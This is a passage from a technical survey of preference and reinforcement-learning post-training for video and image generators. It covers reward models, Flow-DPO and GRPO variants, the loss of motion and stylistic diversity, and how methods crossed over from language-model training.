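- **Text alignment:** do the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt?

The annotators also scored each video from 1 to 5. A reward model trained on these scores correctly predicted 65.6% of clear choices about motion, while one trained on the pairwise comparisons predicted 73.5%.

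Ties matter more here than in most image datasets. On the test set, random scores reach 59% accuracy for motion when ties count, apparently because annotators saw no difference in about that share of pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes ties:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\,e^{r_B}}$$

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after subtracting the probabilities that $A$ wins and that $B$ wins. With $\theta$ set to 5, two equally good clips tie two-thirds of the time, and each wins one-sixth of the time. A clip must score 1.6 points higher than the other to win half the time. Modeling ties this way raised accuracy on visual quality from 52% to 61% when ties were included, and hardly changed overall accuracy when ties were excluded.

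VideoReward is built on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, and samples two frames per second of video. It scores visual and motion quality before processing the prompt, so that changing the prompt can't change the same clip's score for something like sharpness.

VideoReward correctly predicted 73.6% of clear overall preferences on 26,500 new pairs of videos from recent generators. VideoScore, an earlier reward model trained mostly on short, low-resolution clips, predicted 50.2%, no better than chance. On a benchmark of older videos, VideoReward scored 72.9% and VideoScore 71.7%. A video reward model can thus become useless for judging newer videos within about a year as generators improve. VideoReward's lead may be somewhat inflated because its developers also collected the labels for the newer test.

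### Flow-DPO and its alternatives

The team then tested several ways of training an internal 1-billion-parameter generator. It relabelled the training pairs using the average of VideoReward's three scores. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained only on the preferred clip in each pair, Flow-RWR weighted clips by their rewards, and Flow-DPO adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow matching.

The adaptation has a catch. Converting errors in predicted noise into errors in predicted velocity changes the strength of the DPO penalty from a constant $\beta$ to

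$$\beta_t = \beta\,(1-t)^2$$

About 81% of the penalty remains at $t=0.1$, when the clip is nearly finished, but only 1% remains at $t=0.9$, when it is mostly noise. The penalty therefore does little to restrain the model in the early steps that determine the composition. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping $\beta$ constant.

The table gives win rates against the untrained model on VideoGen-Eval, a public set of prompts, with VideoReward as judge. The untrained model scored 83.19 on VBench, a separate automatic benchmark.

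| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on winners | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.31 |
| Flow-RWR | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.27 |
| Flow-DPO, changing penalty | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.90 |
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.41 |

Training with the formula taken directly from the derivation led to reward hacking. The trained model's clips had better visual quality and motion than the original model's but followed the prompt much less closely. Training with a constant penalty improved visual quality, motion and prompt following.

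The size of the improvement is less certain. VideoReward both labeled the training data and scored the results, and the VBench total rose by only 0.22 points. Liu and colleagues report that human raters confirmed the improvement. They also found that too much Flow-DPO training seriously damaged the videos, so they trained only LoRA weights.

A third method, Flow-NRG, leaves the generator unchanged and uses the gradient of a reward to steer each sampling step. Users can choose how much weight to give each quality. With all the weight on text alignment, the steered clips won 70% of comparisons on that measure. With the weight split between looks and motion, they won 86% on looks and 93% on motion, but only 27% on text alignment.

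### What ByteDance and Tencent report

ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes three reward models. The first scores how well a video matches its prompt and whether bodies and objects hold their shape. The second scores motion, including how large and lively it is. The third scores the look of selected keyframes, on the reasoning that a video's beauty comes mainly from them.

The team trains the generator to raise the combined score directly, much as ReFL does for images. It reports that this worked better than DPO, PPO (an older reinforcement learning method) or GRPO, but gives no figures. A second model, which has its own reward training, enlarges the 480p clips to 720p or 1080p.

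In June 2025, Seedance 1.0 led Google's Veo 3 Preview by 61 points for text-to-video on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which implies a win rate of about 59%. For animating a given image, it led by 125 points, which implies a win rate of about 67%. *RewardDance* (2025) reports a much narrower lead when people rated only how well the videos matched the prompt. Seedance 1.0, trained with the RewardDance reward model, scored 1.66, and Veo 3 scored 1.63.

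To train HunyuanVideo 1.5 to generate video from a starting image, Tencent goes straight from fine-tuning to online reinforcement learning with MixGRPO. For generation from text alone, it first runs DPO on pairs that people labelled for roughly 10,000 prompts. It added this stage because existing reward models couldn't detect fine differences in motion. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) also describes a DPO stage, with a reward model that its developers regularly retrain on new human labels.

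More than 100 professional assessors compared HunyuanVideo 1.5 with its rivals on 300 text prompts:

| Rival | HunyuanVideo 1.5 better | Rival better | Both good | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 34.9% | 17.8% | 6.6% | 40.7% |
| Kling 2.1 Master | 31.6% | 19.0% | 6.8% | 42.8% |
| Seedance Pro | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| Veo 3 | 24.6% | 35.0% | 9.7% | 30.7% |

The last column shows that the assessors thought both clips were bad in about two in five comparisons with the first three rivals, which a simple win rate would not show. The comparisons are also between whole models, so they don't show how much DPO or reinforcement learning contributed.

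In this research, other groups mostly use Alibaba's open Wan models for comparison or for their own experiments. RPO, for example, was tested on Wan2.2, but those tests don't show how Alibaba itself trained the model.

*Seedance 2.0* (2026) has the most detailed recent ratings. Experts scored clips from 1 to 5, and the percentages are the share of clips rated 3 or higher, which ByteDance counts as usable.

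| Model | Motion | Usable motion | Looks | Usable looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 3.75 | 98% | 3.67 | 96% |
| Kling 3.0 | 3.10 | 83% | 3.36 | 91% |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.73 | 67% | 2.88 | 74% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 2.69 | 65% | 2.82 | 63% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 2.39 | 47% | 3.19 | 97% |

ByteDance designed this test and ran it on its own product, but public votes gave a similar result. In April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led Veo 3.1 by 79 points on Arena's text-to-video leaderboard, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 61%. Seedance 2.0's score was still marked as preliminary.

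Seedance 1.5, in the bottom row, had already been trained with rewards for motion, appearance and sound. Nearly all of its clips looked good enough to use, but fewer than half had good enough motion.

These comparisons rate OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo only as finished products. As with the two companies' image generators, the ratings don't show whether preference training contributed to the results.

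### Rewards for sound

*Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) extended ByteDance's reward training to sound and made it nearly three times as fast. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) combined eight rewards in three groups, for picture, sound and synchronisation. The picture rewards affected only the video part of the model, and the sound rewards affected only the audio part. The synchronisation rewards affected both, because the error could be in either the lip movements or the voice.

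Rewards of this kind need their own human labels. *VA-Judger* (2026) trained a reward model first on easy pairs of clips with sound, then on hard ones, and finally used reinforcement learning on 9,136 hard pairs that people had labelled.

Training on sound and picture together can improve one at the expense of the other. *AV-GRPO* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of the open model LTX-2.3 raised audio quality from 5.10 to 5.80. Training only LoRA weights also improved the sound, but it lowered visual quality very slightly, from 5.86 to 5.82, while most other measures improved.

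### Why motion disappears

Video generators make far fewer mistakes when little in the scene moves. In a typical preference pair, one clip is nearly still but clean, while the other shows the requested action with a distorted arm or some flicker. Raters tend to choose the clean clip. *DenseDPO* (2025) explains that the resulting dataset contains too many preferred clips that are nearly still, and reports that ordinary DPO substantially reduced motion in its generator.

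Reward models can make this worse. HPSv3 scores single images, so a video of a motionless portrait can get a high score on every frame. VideoReward, which later papers usually call VideoAlign, also offers little protection. Under its guidelines, annotators mark down still scenes, but this is one of six points under motion quality, and a nearly still clip does well on several of the others, such as stability between frames.

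*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) measured the effect with VBench's Dynamic Degree, the percentage of clips with substantial movement:

| Training reward | Dynamic Degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.17 | – |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 for visual quality | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same, plus a motion reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

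The percentages correspond to 39 of 72 clips moving before training and two of 72 after training on VideoAlign alone. Switching to HPSv3 raised the overall score by nine points but left almost all clips motionless, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen this model for its attractive clips and missed the lack of motion. Kandinsky 6.0 Video also uses HPSv3 and VideoAlign as its picture rewards. This is a good reason to check whether it lost motion too, though it doesn't prove that it did, since its training differs in other ways.

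Reward fine-tuning can also reduce motion in video editing models. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), motion in UniVideo's outputs fell by 61% after reward fine-tuning, while an automatic score of how well they matched the text improved. Fine-tuning with a reward model that also took the changes between frames as input kept motion near its starting level.

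Slow motion is a subtler version of the same failure. According to *Seedance 1.5 pro*, several leading models slow the action down, which makes their videos look more stable. ByteDance's evaluators therefore also rate "vividness", which covers action, camera movement, atmosphere and emotion.

### Measuring and rewarding movement

The motion reward in the last row of the table uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. A developer can use the same estimate to monitor training. If $u_i(p)$ is the movement of point $p$ after frame $i$, and $\bar u_i$ is the typical movement across the whole frame, a simple measure for a clip of $N$ frames is

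$$M = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \operatorname{mean}_p \big\|u_i(p) - \bar u_i\big\|$$

Subtracting $\bar u_i$ removes most of the motion caused by a steady camera pan. Without this step, a generator could earn the reward by panning past a motionless dancer. The motion reward in *NoisEasier* (2026) likewise encourages local movement and discounts movement of the whole frame.

VBench also uses optical flow to measure Dynamic Degree, so the rise to 75 partly reflects training on the test's own measure. That score is also well above the original 54, and a higher score isn't always better. Some prompts, such as a sleeping cat, should produce hardly any movement, and flickering textures and shaking objects can also raise the score. Dynamic Degree therefore works better with a target range for each prompt than as a score to maximise.

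Developers can also correct the preference pairs. *DenseDPO* generates both clips in a pair with similar motion, so raters choose between them based on distortions and flicker. ByteDance's annotators for Seedance 1.0 pick the best and worst clips on one quality, but the best clip must not be inferior on the others, so a clip can't be chosen for its looks if its motion is worse.

A reward model trained specifically on motion may preserve the amount of movement in a generator's videos without increasing it much. In *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), one such model raised the smoothness score of the open generator CogVideoX from 86.5 to 90.3, but Dynamic Degree, which measures the amount of movement, rose only from 31.3 to 32.0. Subjects' appearance also became slightly less consistent across the generators tested.

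Before training, a developer can set aside some prompts that need large movements, such as a gymnast's backflip, and others that need almost none. Comparing $M$ at every checkpoint with the original model's value on these prompts will catch both frozen clips and slow motion. People still have to watch the clips at normal speed, because optical flow doesn't distinguish a backflip from a body that melts and re-forms.

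## How image and language-model post-training converged

Most methods for aligning image and video generators began with language models. Pretraining teaches a language model to continue web text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it may respond to a question with more questions, much as an image generator may respond to a prompt with a cluttered snapshot. In March 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper showed that training on people's judgments made a language model much better at doing what users asked, and image researchers soon tried the same approach.

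### What crossed over, and when

GRPO comes from DeepSeekMath, a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on mathematical reasoning. Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 paper, trained language models on checklist scores. On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own output while a stronger teacher corrects each step. GKD established this method for language models, and *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to flow matching. The table uses the date each paper first appeared.

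| Idea | Language models | Image generators | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | InstructGPT, March 2022 | Lee, Liu and colleagues, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Tuning on few examples | LIMA, May 2023 | Emu, September 2023 | 4 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | Diffusion-DPO, November 2023 | 6 months |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | Flow-GRPO, May 2025 | 15 months |
| Rubric rewards | Rubrics as Rewards, July 2025 | Krea 2, June 2026 | 11 months, but see below |
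| Mid-training | common by 2024 | Krea 2, June 2026 | unclear |
| On-policy distillation | GKD, June 2023 | Fang and colleagues, May 2026 | 35 months |

The two longest delays are shorter if measured from when the method became widely known rather than when it was first published. GRPO drew wide attention with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, four months before Flow-GRPO. On-policy distillation drew renewed attention in late 2025, and Fang and colleagues point to its use in large language models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5. Image researchers seem to adopt a method within months of its success in a large language model, however old the original paper is.

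Image developers may have borrowed little more than the names of rubric rewards and mid-training from language-model work. *DreamSync* was already filtering generated images with about ten questions per prompt in 2023. Stable Diffusion 1 had a kind of mid-training in 2022, when its training moved from the whole web collection to images with high aesthetic scores.

### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, a recipe with nearly every part

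Alibaba's Qwen team makes both language models and image generators, and its June 2026 recipe combines most of the ideas in the table. The base model, Qwen-Image-2.0, can generate and edit images with the same weights. According to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the team sorts the model's failures by cause. It addresses missing knowledge with more pretraining data, misread prompts with a better prompt rewriter, and poor alignment with changes to the rewards.

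*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* describes the reinforcement learning. The reward models are vision-language models that reason in writing before they score an image from 1 to 5. The reward is the average score, weighted by the probability $p$ that the model gives each one:

$$R(x,c) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\;p(s \mid x, c)$$

If the model gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.7 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 4.3. Two images that would both get a 4 can therefore have different rewards.

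The Qwen team trained its reward models on absolute scores from annotators. It had also tried preference pairs, but a generator trained with the pair-based reward produced coarser textures and more artifacts. The evidence is a handful of example images, and the annotators who compared pairs followed different criteria. VideoReward's developers found that pairs worked better for motion, but they measured how accurately the reward model predicted people's choices, while the Qwen team examined the generator's images.

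Generation and editing need different rewards, so each had its own GRPO-based run. The generation run used rewards for prompt match, aesthetics and portraits, weighted by prompt type. The editing run used one reward for following the instruction and another for preserving the person's face. The face reward came from a separate face-identity model because the vision-language model missed subtle changes.

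Before training, the base model generated a group of images for each candidate prompt. The team kept the prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest reward exceeded a threshold. Sun and colleagues also recommend dropping prompts with little reward spread, because GRPO can turn tiny differences into large updates. Filtering only at the start permanently excludes prompts on which every image fails, even if the model could have learned from them later. Krea avoids this by checking the spread throughout training.

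The team tried three ways of using classifier-free guidance:

| Guidance when sampling | Guidance in the training loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | images collapsed |
| no | no | rewards rose, but the model lost styles and celebrities' faces |
| yes | no | stable, with styles and knowledge preserved |

It chose the third. It also trained on only some of the 40 sampling steps, mostly the noisy early ones that set the layout, because training on all of them led to reward hacking within a few iterations.

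### Merging two teachers into one student

The two runs produced a model that was good at generating and another that was good at editing, and each could be worse at the other's task. On-policy distillation combines them. The student starts from the base model, generates an image with its current weights, and stores every intermediate state. At each state, the teacher for that task predicts a velocity, and the student learns to match it:

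$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|v_\theta(x_{t_n}, t_n, c) - v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n}, t_n, c)\big\|^2\right]$$

The student trains on states from its own sampling, so it learns to recover from its own mistakes, which would rarely appear in the teachers' states. This stage needs no reward model, and every step gets its own correction instead of sharing one score for the finished image. The teachers use guidance while the student doesn't, so the student learns to reproduce guidance's effect with one prediction per step.

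A student model that closely matches its teacher's velocities may still produce different images. The Qwen team shows that the distance between the student's and teacher's image distributions is at most the square root of the average velocity error, multiplied by $\exp\!\big(\int_0^1 L_t\,dt\big)$, where $L_t$ limits how sharply the teacher's velocity can change between neighbouring states. If $L_t$ averages 5, this factor is about 148, so the guarantee can be very loose.

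The Qwen team reports that distillation beat a single run on mixed generation and editing tasks, but its only evidence is example images. Fang and colleagues give numerical results for a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, though all their tasks are text-to-image. They added rewards to GRPO one at a time, then trained a separate teacher for each skill and distilled the teachers into one student.

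| Training | GenEval | Spelling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval reward | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Spelling reward added | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| PickScore added | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| DeQA, a technical quality score, added | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Separate teachers, then distillation | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Training on each new reward lowered the scores on skills already learned, and distillation avoided most of that decline. However, some of the student's advantage may come from its starting point, which was either a merger of the teachers or a model fine-tuned on their images.

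Distillation from several teachers can also create conflicts, and *DreOPD* (2026) points out that the student tends to settle somewhere between them. *WeLM-Image* (2026) also uses separate teachers for generation and editing, but adds one to guide the noisy early steps, where the layout forms. In *Self-OPD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use no teachers. Their model tries several random continuations at each step, finishes the images, and learns from the rewards.

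### What the Qwen team gained

In blind votes, the text-to-image Arena score rose by 78 points to 1193, and the editing score rose by 93 to 1349. These gains imply that the new model would win about 61% of text-to-image votes and 63% of editing votes against the old one. The overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench rose by 2.61 points to 57.84, still almost seven points behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

The votes are the stronger evidence, because the benchmark and its automatic judge both come from the Qwen team. On the benchmark, creative generation improved by 6.72 points and real-world fidelity by 4.29. Aesthetics had its own reward but improved by only 1.57, the least of the five categories. All these figures compare the base model with the final one, so they don't show how much the filter, the guidance or the distillation contributed.

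### What does not carry over

DPO and GRPO both need the probability of the model's output. An ordinary language model can compute it exactly in one pass through the network, but the image versions of both methods rely on substitutes. Zheng and colleagues call the lack of an exact probability a central challenge in transferring reinforcement learning to diffusion models.

In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the loss, the probability estimate and the sampler on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The estimate had the greatest effect. The bound behind the ordinary denoising loss, which needs only the finished image, worked better than Flow-GRPO's estimate, which combines the probabilities of the sampling steps. With this bound, the GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times as efficiently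 as with Flow-GRPO. Removing GRPO's clipping made almost no difference.

The obstacle comes from diffusion and has little to do with images. Some newer language models also generate by denoising, and *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the probability of their outputs also can't be computed exactly. It rejects the lower bound on that probability as biased and noisy, while *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) defends it, so the best substitute is disputed for language models as well.

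Randomness works differently as well. During reinforcement learning, a language model can become almost certain of each next token. Developers can detect this by tracking entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. In Flow-GRPO, the network sets only the mean of each random step, and the developer's schedule sets the size of the noise. For an image with $d$ numbers, the entropy of a step is

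$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\log\!\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,|\Delta t|\big)$$

Entropy doesn't depend on the weights $\theta$, so training can't change it. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) confirms that entropy stayed almost constant during training while the images became less varied in the reward model's representation of them. A developer who relied on a drop in entropy, the usual warning sign in language models, would miss this loss of variety.

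With guidance, the images come from a different distribution than the one the loss trains, a mismatch that language models don't usually have. Choi and colleagues leave guidance out for this reason, as Krea does. The Qwen team accepts the mismatch because its model lost knowledge without guidance. Both findings may be right, since models can depend on guidance to different degrees. The Qwen team's rewards also kept rising as celebrities' faces disappeared, so tests that track only the reward could miss the lost knowledge.

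Finally, a program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests, but few image requests have a correct answer. Requests that specify counts, positions or spelling come closest, but the checker is usually another neural network that makes mistakes. Most image rewards are continuous scores from learned models. Choi and colleagues note that these scores often differ very little within a group, which makes GRPO's division by the standard deviation riskier than with right-or-wrong rewards.

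### One run for the words and the picture

Some models write text and draw images with the same network, so one reinforcement learning run can train both. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, did this with Bagel, an open model that can reason in writing before it draws. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of reasoning and draws an image from each. A reward model scores only the image. Its advantage then trains both the tokens and the denoising steps:

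$$J = J_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,J_{\text{image}}$$

The team set $\lambda$ to 1. All models in the table write their reasoning first. The prompt-match score comes from an internal test with 150 prompts.

| Training after fine-tuning | Prompt match | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.808 | 0.88 |
| Image only | 0.821 | 0.86 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.90 |

Training both parts worked best, though its lead over training one part is small for a test of this size. A version based on the denoising bound collapsed in joint training, so the advantage Choi and colleagues found may not extend to every model.

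The evidence that the model reasons better is weaker. For a prompt about a boy holding a piece of wood while a girl draws on it, the published reasoning is little more than "accurate; no alterations are necessary". The detailed description that follows it probably helps the image more. Since the reward depends only on the image, training can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to precede a good image, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

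They also weighted the KL penalty equally at every step. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the standard penalty for the same difference in velocity is 81 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$, which leaves the early steps almost unrestrained. Equal weighting prevented the grid-like artifacts that appeared with the standard penalty. The constant penalty in Flow-DPO for video solved a similar problem.

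*DeepGen 1.0* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) joins a vision-language model to an image generator, with 5 billion parameters in total. Its 128 "think tokens" are learned inputs, not written reasoning, and its reinforcement learning samples only images. Training raised the word accuracy of text in its images from 66% to 75%, but its score on RISE, a test of edits that require reasoning, fell from 13.3 to 10.8.

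To limit such regressions, the developers also trained the model with the ordinary denoising loss on their fine-tuning images during reinforcement learning. Without this, overall performance began to decline after about 300 steps, even with a KL penalty. InstructGPT's developers had mixed in pretraining text for much the same reason.

### A shared problem or borrowed tools

There is strong evidence that image researchers borrowed their post-training methods from language-model work. Papers such as *Flow-OPD* name their language-model sources, and the formulas often match symbol for symbol. Some borrowed parts were unnecessary, such as the clipping that Choi and colleagues removed without harm. Image researchers designing methods from scratch would also be unlikely to start with losses that need a probability their models can't compute.

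The borrowed tools worked partly because image and language models have similar problems. Both learn to imitate web data that differs from what users want, and both can exploit an imperfect reward or lose old skills while gaining new ones. Image developers had also used checklists and late training on better data before those practices had their current names. Some tools came from outside both fields. The Bradley-Terry formula dates from 1952, and PPO, which GRPO simplifies, was first tested on simulated robots and video games.

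Ideas have also begun to move from image models to language models. *LaDi-RL* (2026) uses Flow-GRPO, a method built for image generation, to train a language model that reasons through diffusion. This transfer makes sense if the two fields share the same problem.

Both fields most likely arrived at the same stages because they faced the same problem, and their algorithms look so alike because of borrowing. Developers can therefore copy the order of stages from language models more safely than the details of a loss function, which need testing on the image model itself.

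## The "AI look" and the loss of stylistic diversity

Image generators developed with similar recipes and the same few scorers tend to produce similar pictures. People call this shared style the AI look. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's work on the problem, lists overly smooth skin, blurred backgrounds, bland compositions, and oversaturated or uniformly bright colours. Individual generators also have their own traits, such as the slight yellow tint of ChatGPT's images in 2025.

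Most of these features are easy to measure. A developer can compare generated images with photographs of the same subjects on average saturation, the share of the frame in sharp focus, the amount of fine detail on skin, and the subject's distance from the centre. None is a fault in itself. Portrait photographers, for example, blur backgrounds on purpose. The problem is that a generator produces these features together when the prompt doesn't ask for any of them.

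### A shared default and a narrow range

Complaints about the "AI look" often mix up the default style that several models may share with the tendency one model may have to generate nearly the same picture each time for a prompt. Suppose three models each generate three images of "a baker at work", and someone scores every image from 0 to 10 for glossiness and for the baker's position from left to right. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their pairs of scores.

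| Model | Images (gloss, position) | Average distance between images | Average gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1), (9, 4), (9, 7) | 4.0 | 9 |
| B | (9, 3), (9, 5), (9, 7) | 2.7 | 9 |
| C | (2, 5), (2, 5), (2, 6) | 0.7 | 2 |

Models A and B vary the baker's position, but their pictures are always glossy. Model C has a different style but hardly varies it. A test of variety would rank A first and C last, but someone tired of glossy pictures might well choose C.

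In practice, researchers replace the hand-made scores with embeddings from an image-recognition network. For $n$ images from one prompt, the average pairwise distance is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Measured diversity depends on the network used to compare the images. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracks LPIPS distance during training to measure differences in how images look, and the variance of DINO embeddings to measure differences in what they show. DINO networks learn to give similar embeddings to recoloured versions of the same picture, so a warm palette shared by eight images may barely lower the DINO variance.

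A style classifier is more useful for finding a shared default. The developer gives several models prompts that describe a subject in detail but name no style, then counts the styles that come back. If $p_k$ is the share of images in style $k$, the effective number of styles is

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

If a model's images are 50% photographs, 25% paintings and 25% drawings, $N$ is 2.8. If training changes the shares to 90%, 5% and 5%, $N$ falls to 1.5. Similar shares across several models suggest a common default, but a classifier can't distinguish a glossy photograph from a plain one unless it has been trained to.

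People can recognise a look even when they have no label for it, so a developer can test for one by showing them photographs and generated images without obvious defects, then asking which are generated and which model made them. Viewers who can spot the generated images but can't identify the model are reacting to something the models share, while those who can also identify the model are recognising its house style.

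### How much variety preference training removes

Zhang and Liu measured how much images from the same prompt varied before and after Flow-GRPO training. They generated eight images for each of 200 prompts, using the same starting noise for both models, and calculated the average distance between DINOv2 embeddings. This distance fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. It fell on every skill, and most on spatial relations, from 0.39 to 0.22.

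Some of this loss is welcome. The original model placed two objects correctly in only 16% of images, so a typical group of eight contained about seven failures, which added variety because they differed from one another. Comparing only the correct images would be fairer and could change the result, since *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work on language models in which preference-tuned models kept more variety among their high-quality outputs. But correctness can't explain all of the loss, because Zhang and Liu found that the newly learned relations appeared in one stereotyped layout, although there are many ways to put a dog to the right of a tie.

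One proposed explanation for the loss of diversity is that training makes the path from noise to a rewarded image more likely. Because the network responds similarly to similar noise, nearby starting points begin to lead to the same image. The sampler still draws noise as randomly as before, but more of it ends in the same few images.

They also tested a released Flow-GRPO model trained without a KL penalty, and it showed both effects. Different starting noise produced almost identical compositions, and images for different prompts shared the same pale background. The reward came from an object detector, which does not score background style. So optimization can create a uniform style without any human preference for it, and that style need not be glossy.

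The GARDO experiments by He and colleagues showed a similar loss of diversity without a KL penalty. Zhang and Liu list several methods that add rewards or restraints for diversity because GRPO makes a generator's images more alike. These include GARDO and DiverseGRPO, a 2026 variant of GRPO.

A model can earn high preference scores while its images become less diverse. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO scored very well on the reward model HPSv2.1, but their diversity dropped significantly on DivGenBench, a benchmark made to measure it. DPO can also reduce diversity. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that its method, APO, kept more variety than ordinary DPO on both diversity measures, and that the gap grew as training continued.

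Developers of image models have good reason to measure variety after every training stage, because measuring only the finished model doesn't show which stage reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some families of language models lose most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. It also reports that some models produce more variety than the data they should match, so a loss of variety isn't inevitable.

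### Possible causes of the look

Researchers have measured some of the suspected causes, while others rest mainly on what developers say they saw.

| Possible cause | Measured evidence | Developers' testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed aesthetic predictors | LAION's predictor favours realistic art, but its auditors trained no generator | Krea blames such predictors for soft, bright images |
| Tuning on one taste | raters preferred Emu's tuned images, but nobody measured its range of styles | Meta's guidelines asked for vivid colour and uncluttered backgrounds |
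| Averaging over raters who disagree | no controlled comparison from Krea | Krea blames mixed tastes for bland images |
| Optimization towards one high-reward mode | variety fell in tests by Zhang and Liu and by He and colleagues | Krea's prompt expander settled on one safe style |
| Guidance | Ho and Salimans found less variety with stronger guidance | none needed for the loss of variety |
| AI-made training images | *MONET* found less variety with heavy use in pretraining | Krea and Meituan report that even small shares affect the output |

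Aesthetic predictors can affect a generator twice, first when developers use them to select its training images and later when they use them to reward its output. According to LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's post, many common predictors are versions of CLIP that process images at only 224×224 pixels. Shrinking a 1024×1024 portrait to that size leaves about 5% of its pixels. Pores and fine hairs disappear, so the predictor has little basis for rating realistic skin above waxy skin.

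Hand-picking training images can introduce the look even without a predictor. Meta's criteria for Emu overlap with the features listed at the start of this section. They favor uncluttered backgrounds, for example, and the easiest way to make a background uncluttered is to blur it. A team that picked grainy street photographs would get a model with a different default style.

Averaging over raters can favour a picture that is nobody's first choice. Imagine that half the raters love fashion photography and the other half love line drawings. On the Bradley-Terry scale, they score three images like this:

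| Image | First half of raters | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 6 | 0 |
| Soft, symmetrical portrait | 4 | 4 |
| Line drawing | 0 | 6 |

The first half of voters choose the soft portrait over the photograph 12% of the time, and the second half choose it 98% of the time. Overall, the portrait wins 55% of votes against the photograph and, by symmetry, 55% against the drawing. A reward model fitted to these votes scores it only 0.2 higher than each rival. If the generator starts out producing all three equally often, training with a KL strength of $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the portrait's odds against each rival by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, so it makes up 79% of the output.

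The result depends on how much people like the compromise. If both halves gave the soft portrait a 2 instead of a 4, it would win only 45% of votes, and training would make it rarer. So mixed tastes produce bland images when almost everyone finds the bland option nearly as good as their favourite. This may often be true of pleasant portraits, but it needs testing.

Preference training may make the look of strong guidance a model's default. Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred strongly guided images, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favour the vivid colours that come with guidance. A generator trained on that reward would then produce those colours even when guidance is off.

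Training on generated images can pass one model's style on to the next, which is a plausible reason that images from different companies' models look alike. But *MONET*'s experiment measured variety and didn't trace a particular look from one model to another.

These studies don't vary the six causes one at a time on the same generator, so nobody knows how much each contributes. A developer could easily test the first by training two small generators on equally large image sets, one with high aesthetic scores and one chosen at random after removing broken images, and comparing their default styles before any preference training.

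### Krea's argument for narrowing on purpose

The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* dates the release of the model's weights to July 31, 2025. Krea's goal was to make AI images that don't look like AI. It argued at the release that researchers had focused on benchmarks for counting, positions and prompt-following while the messy realism and variety of early generators disappeared.

Krea thinks pretraining should cover as much of the visual world as possible, including bad images. Post-training should then deliberately push the model towards a small part of what it can draw. Krea sees this narrowing, which researchers call mode collapse and usually treat as a failure, as the purpose of post-training, provided that the developer chooses which part the model is pushed towards.

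According to LoraAI, Krea's recipe starts with a "raw" model because Krea found that most open generators had already been tuned so much that their style was hard to change. Black Forest Labs supplied flux-dev-raw, a 12-billion-parameter checkpoint. Its image quality was well below the best of the time, but it could depict many subjects and styles with coherent structures and had no AI look. Despite its name, the model already reproduced the effect of guidance in a single prediction, so Krea had to design a special loss to fine-tune it.

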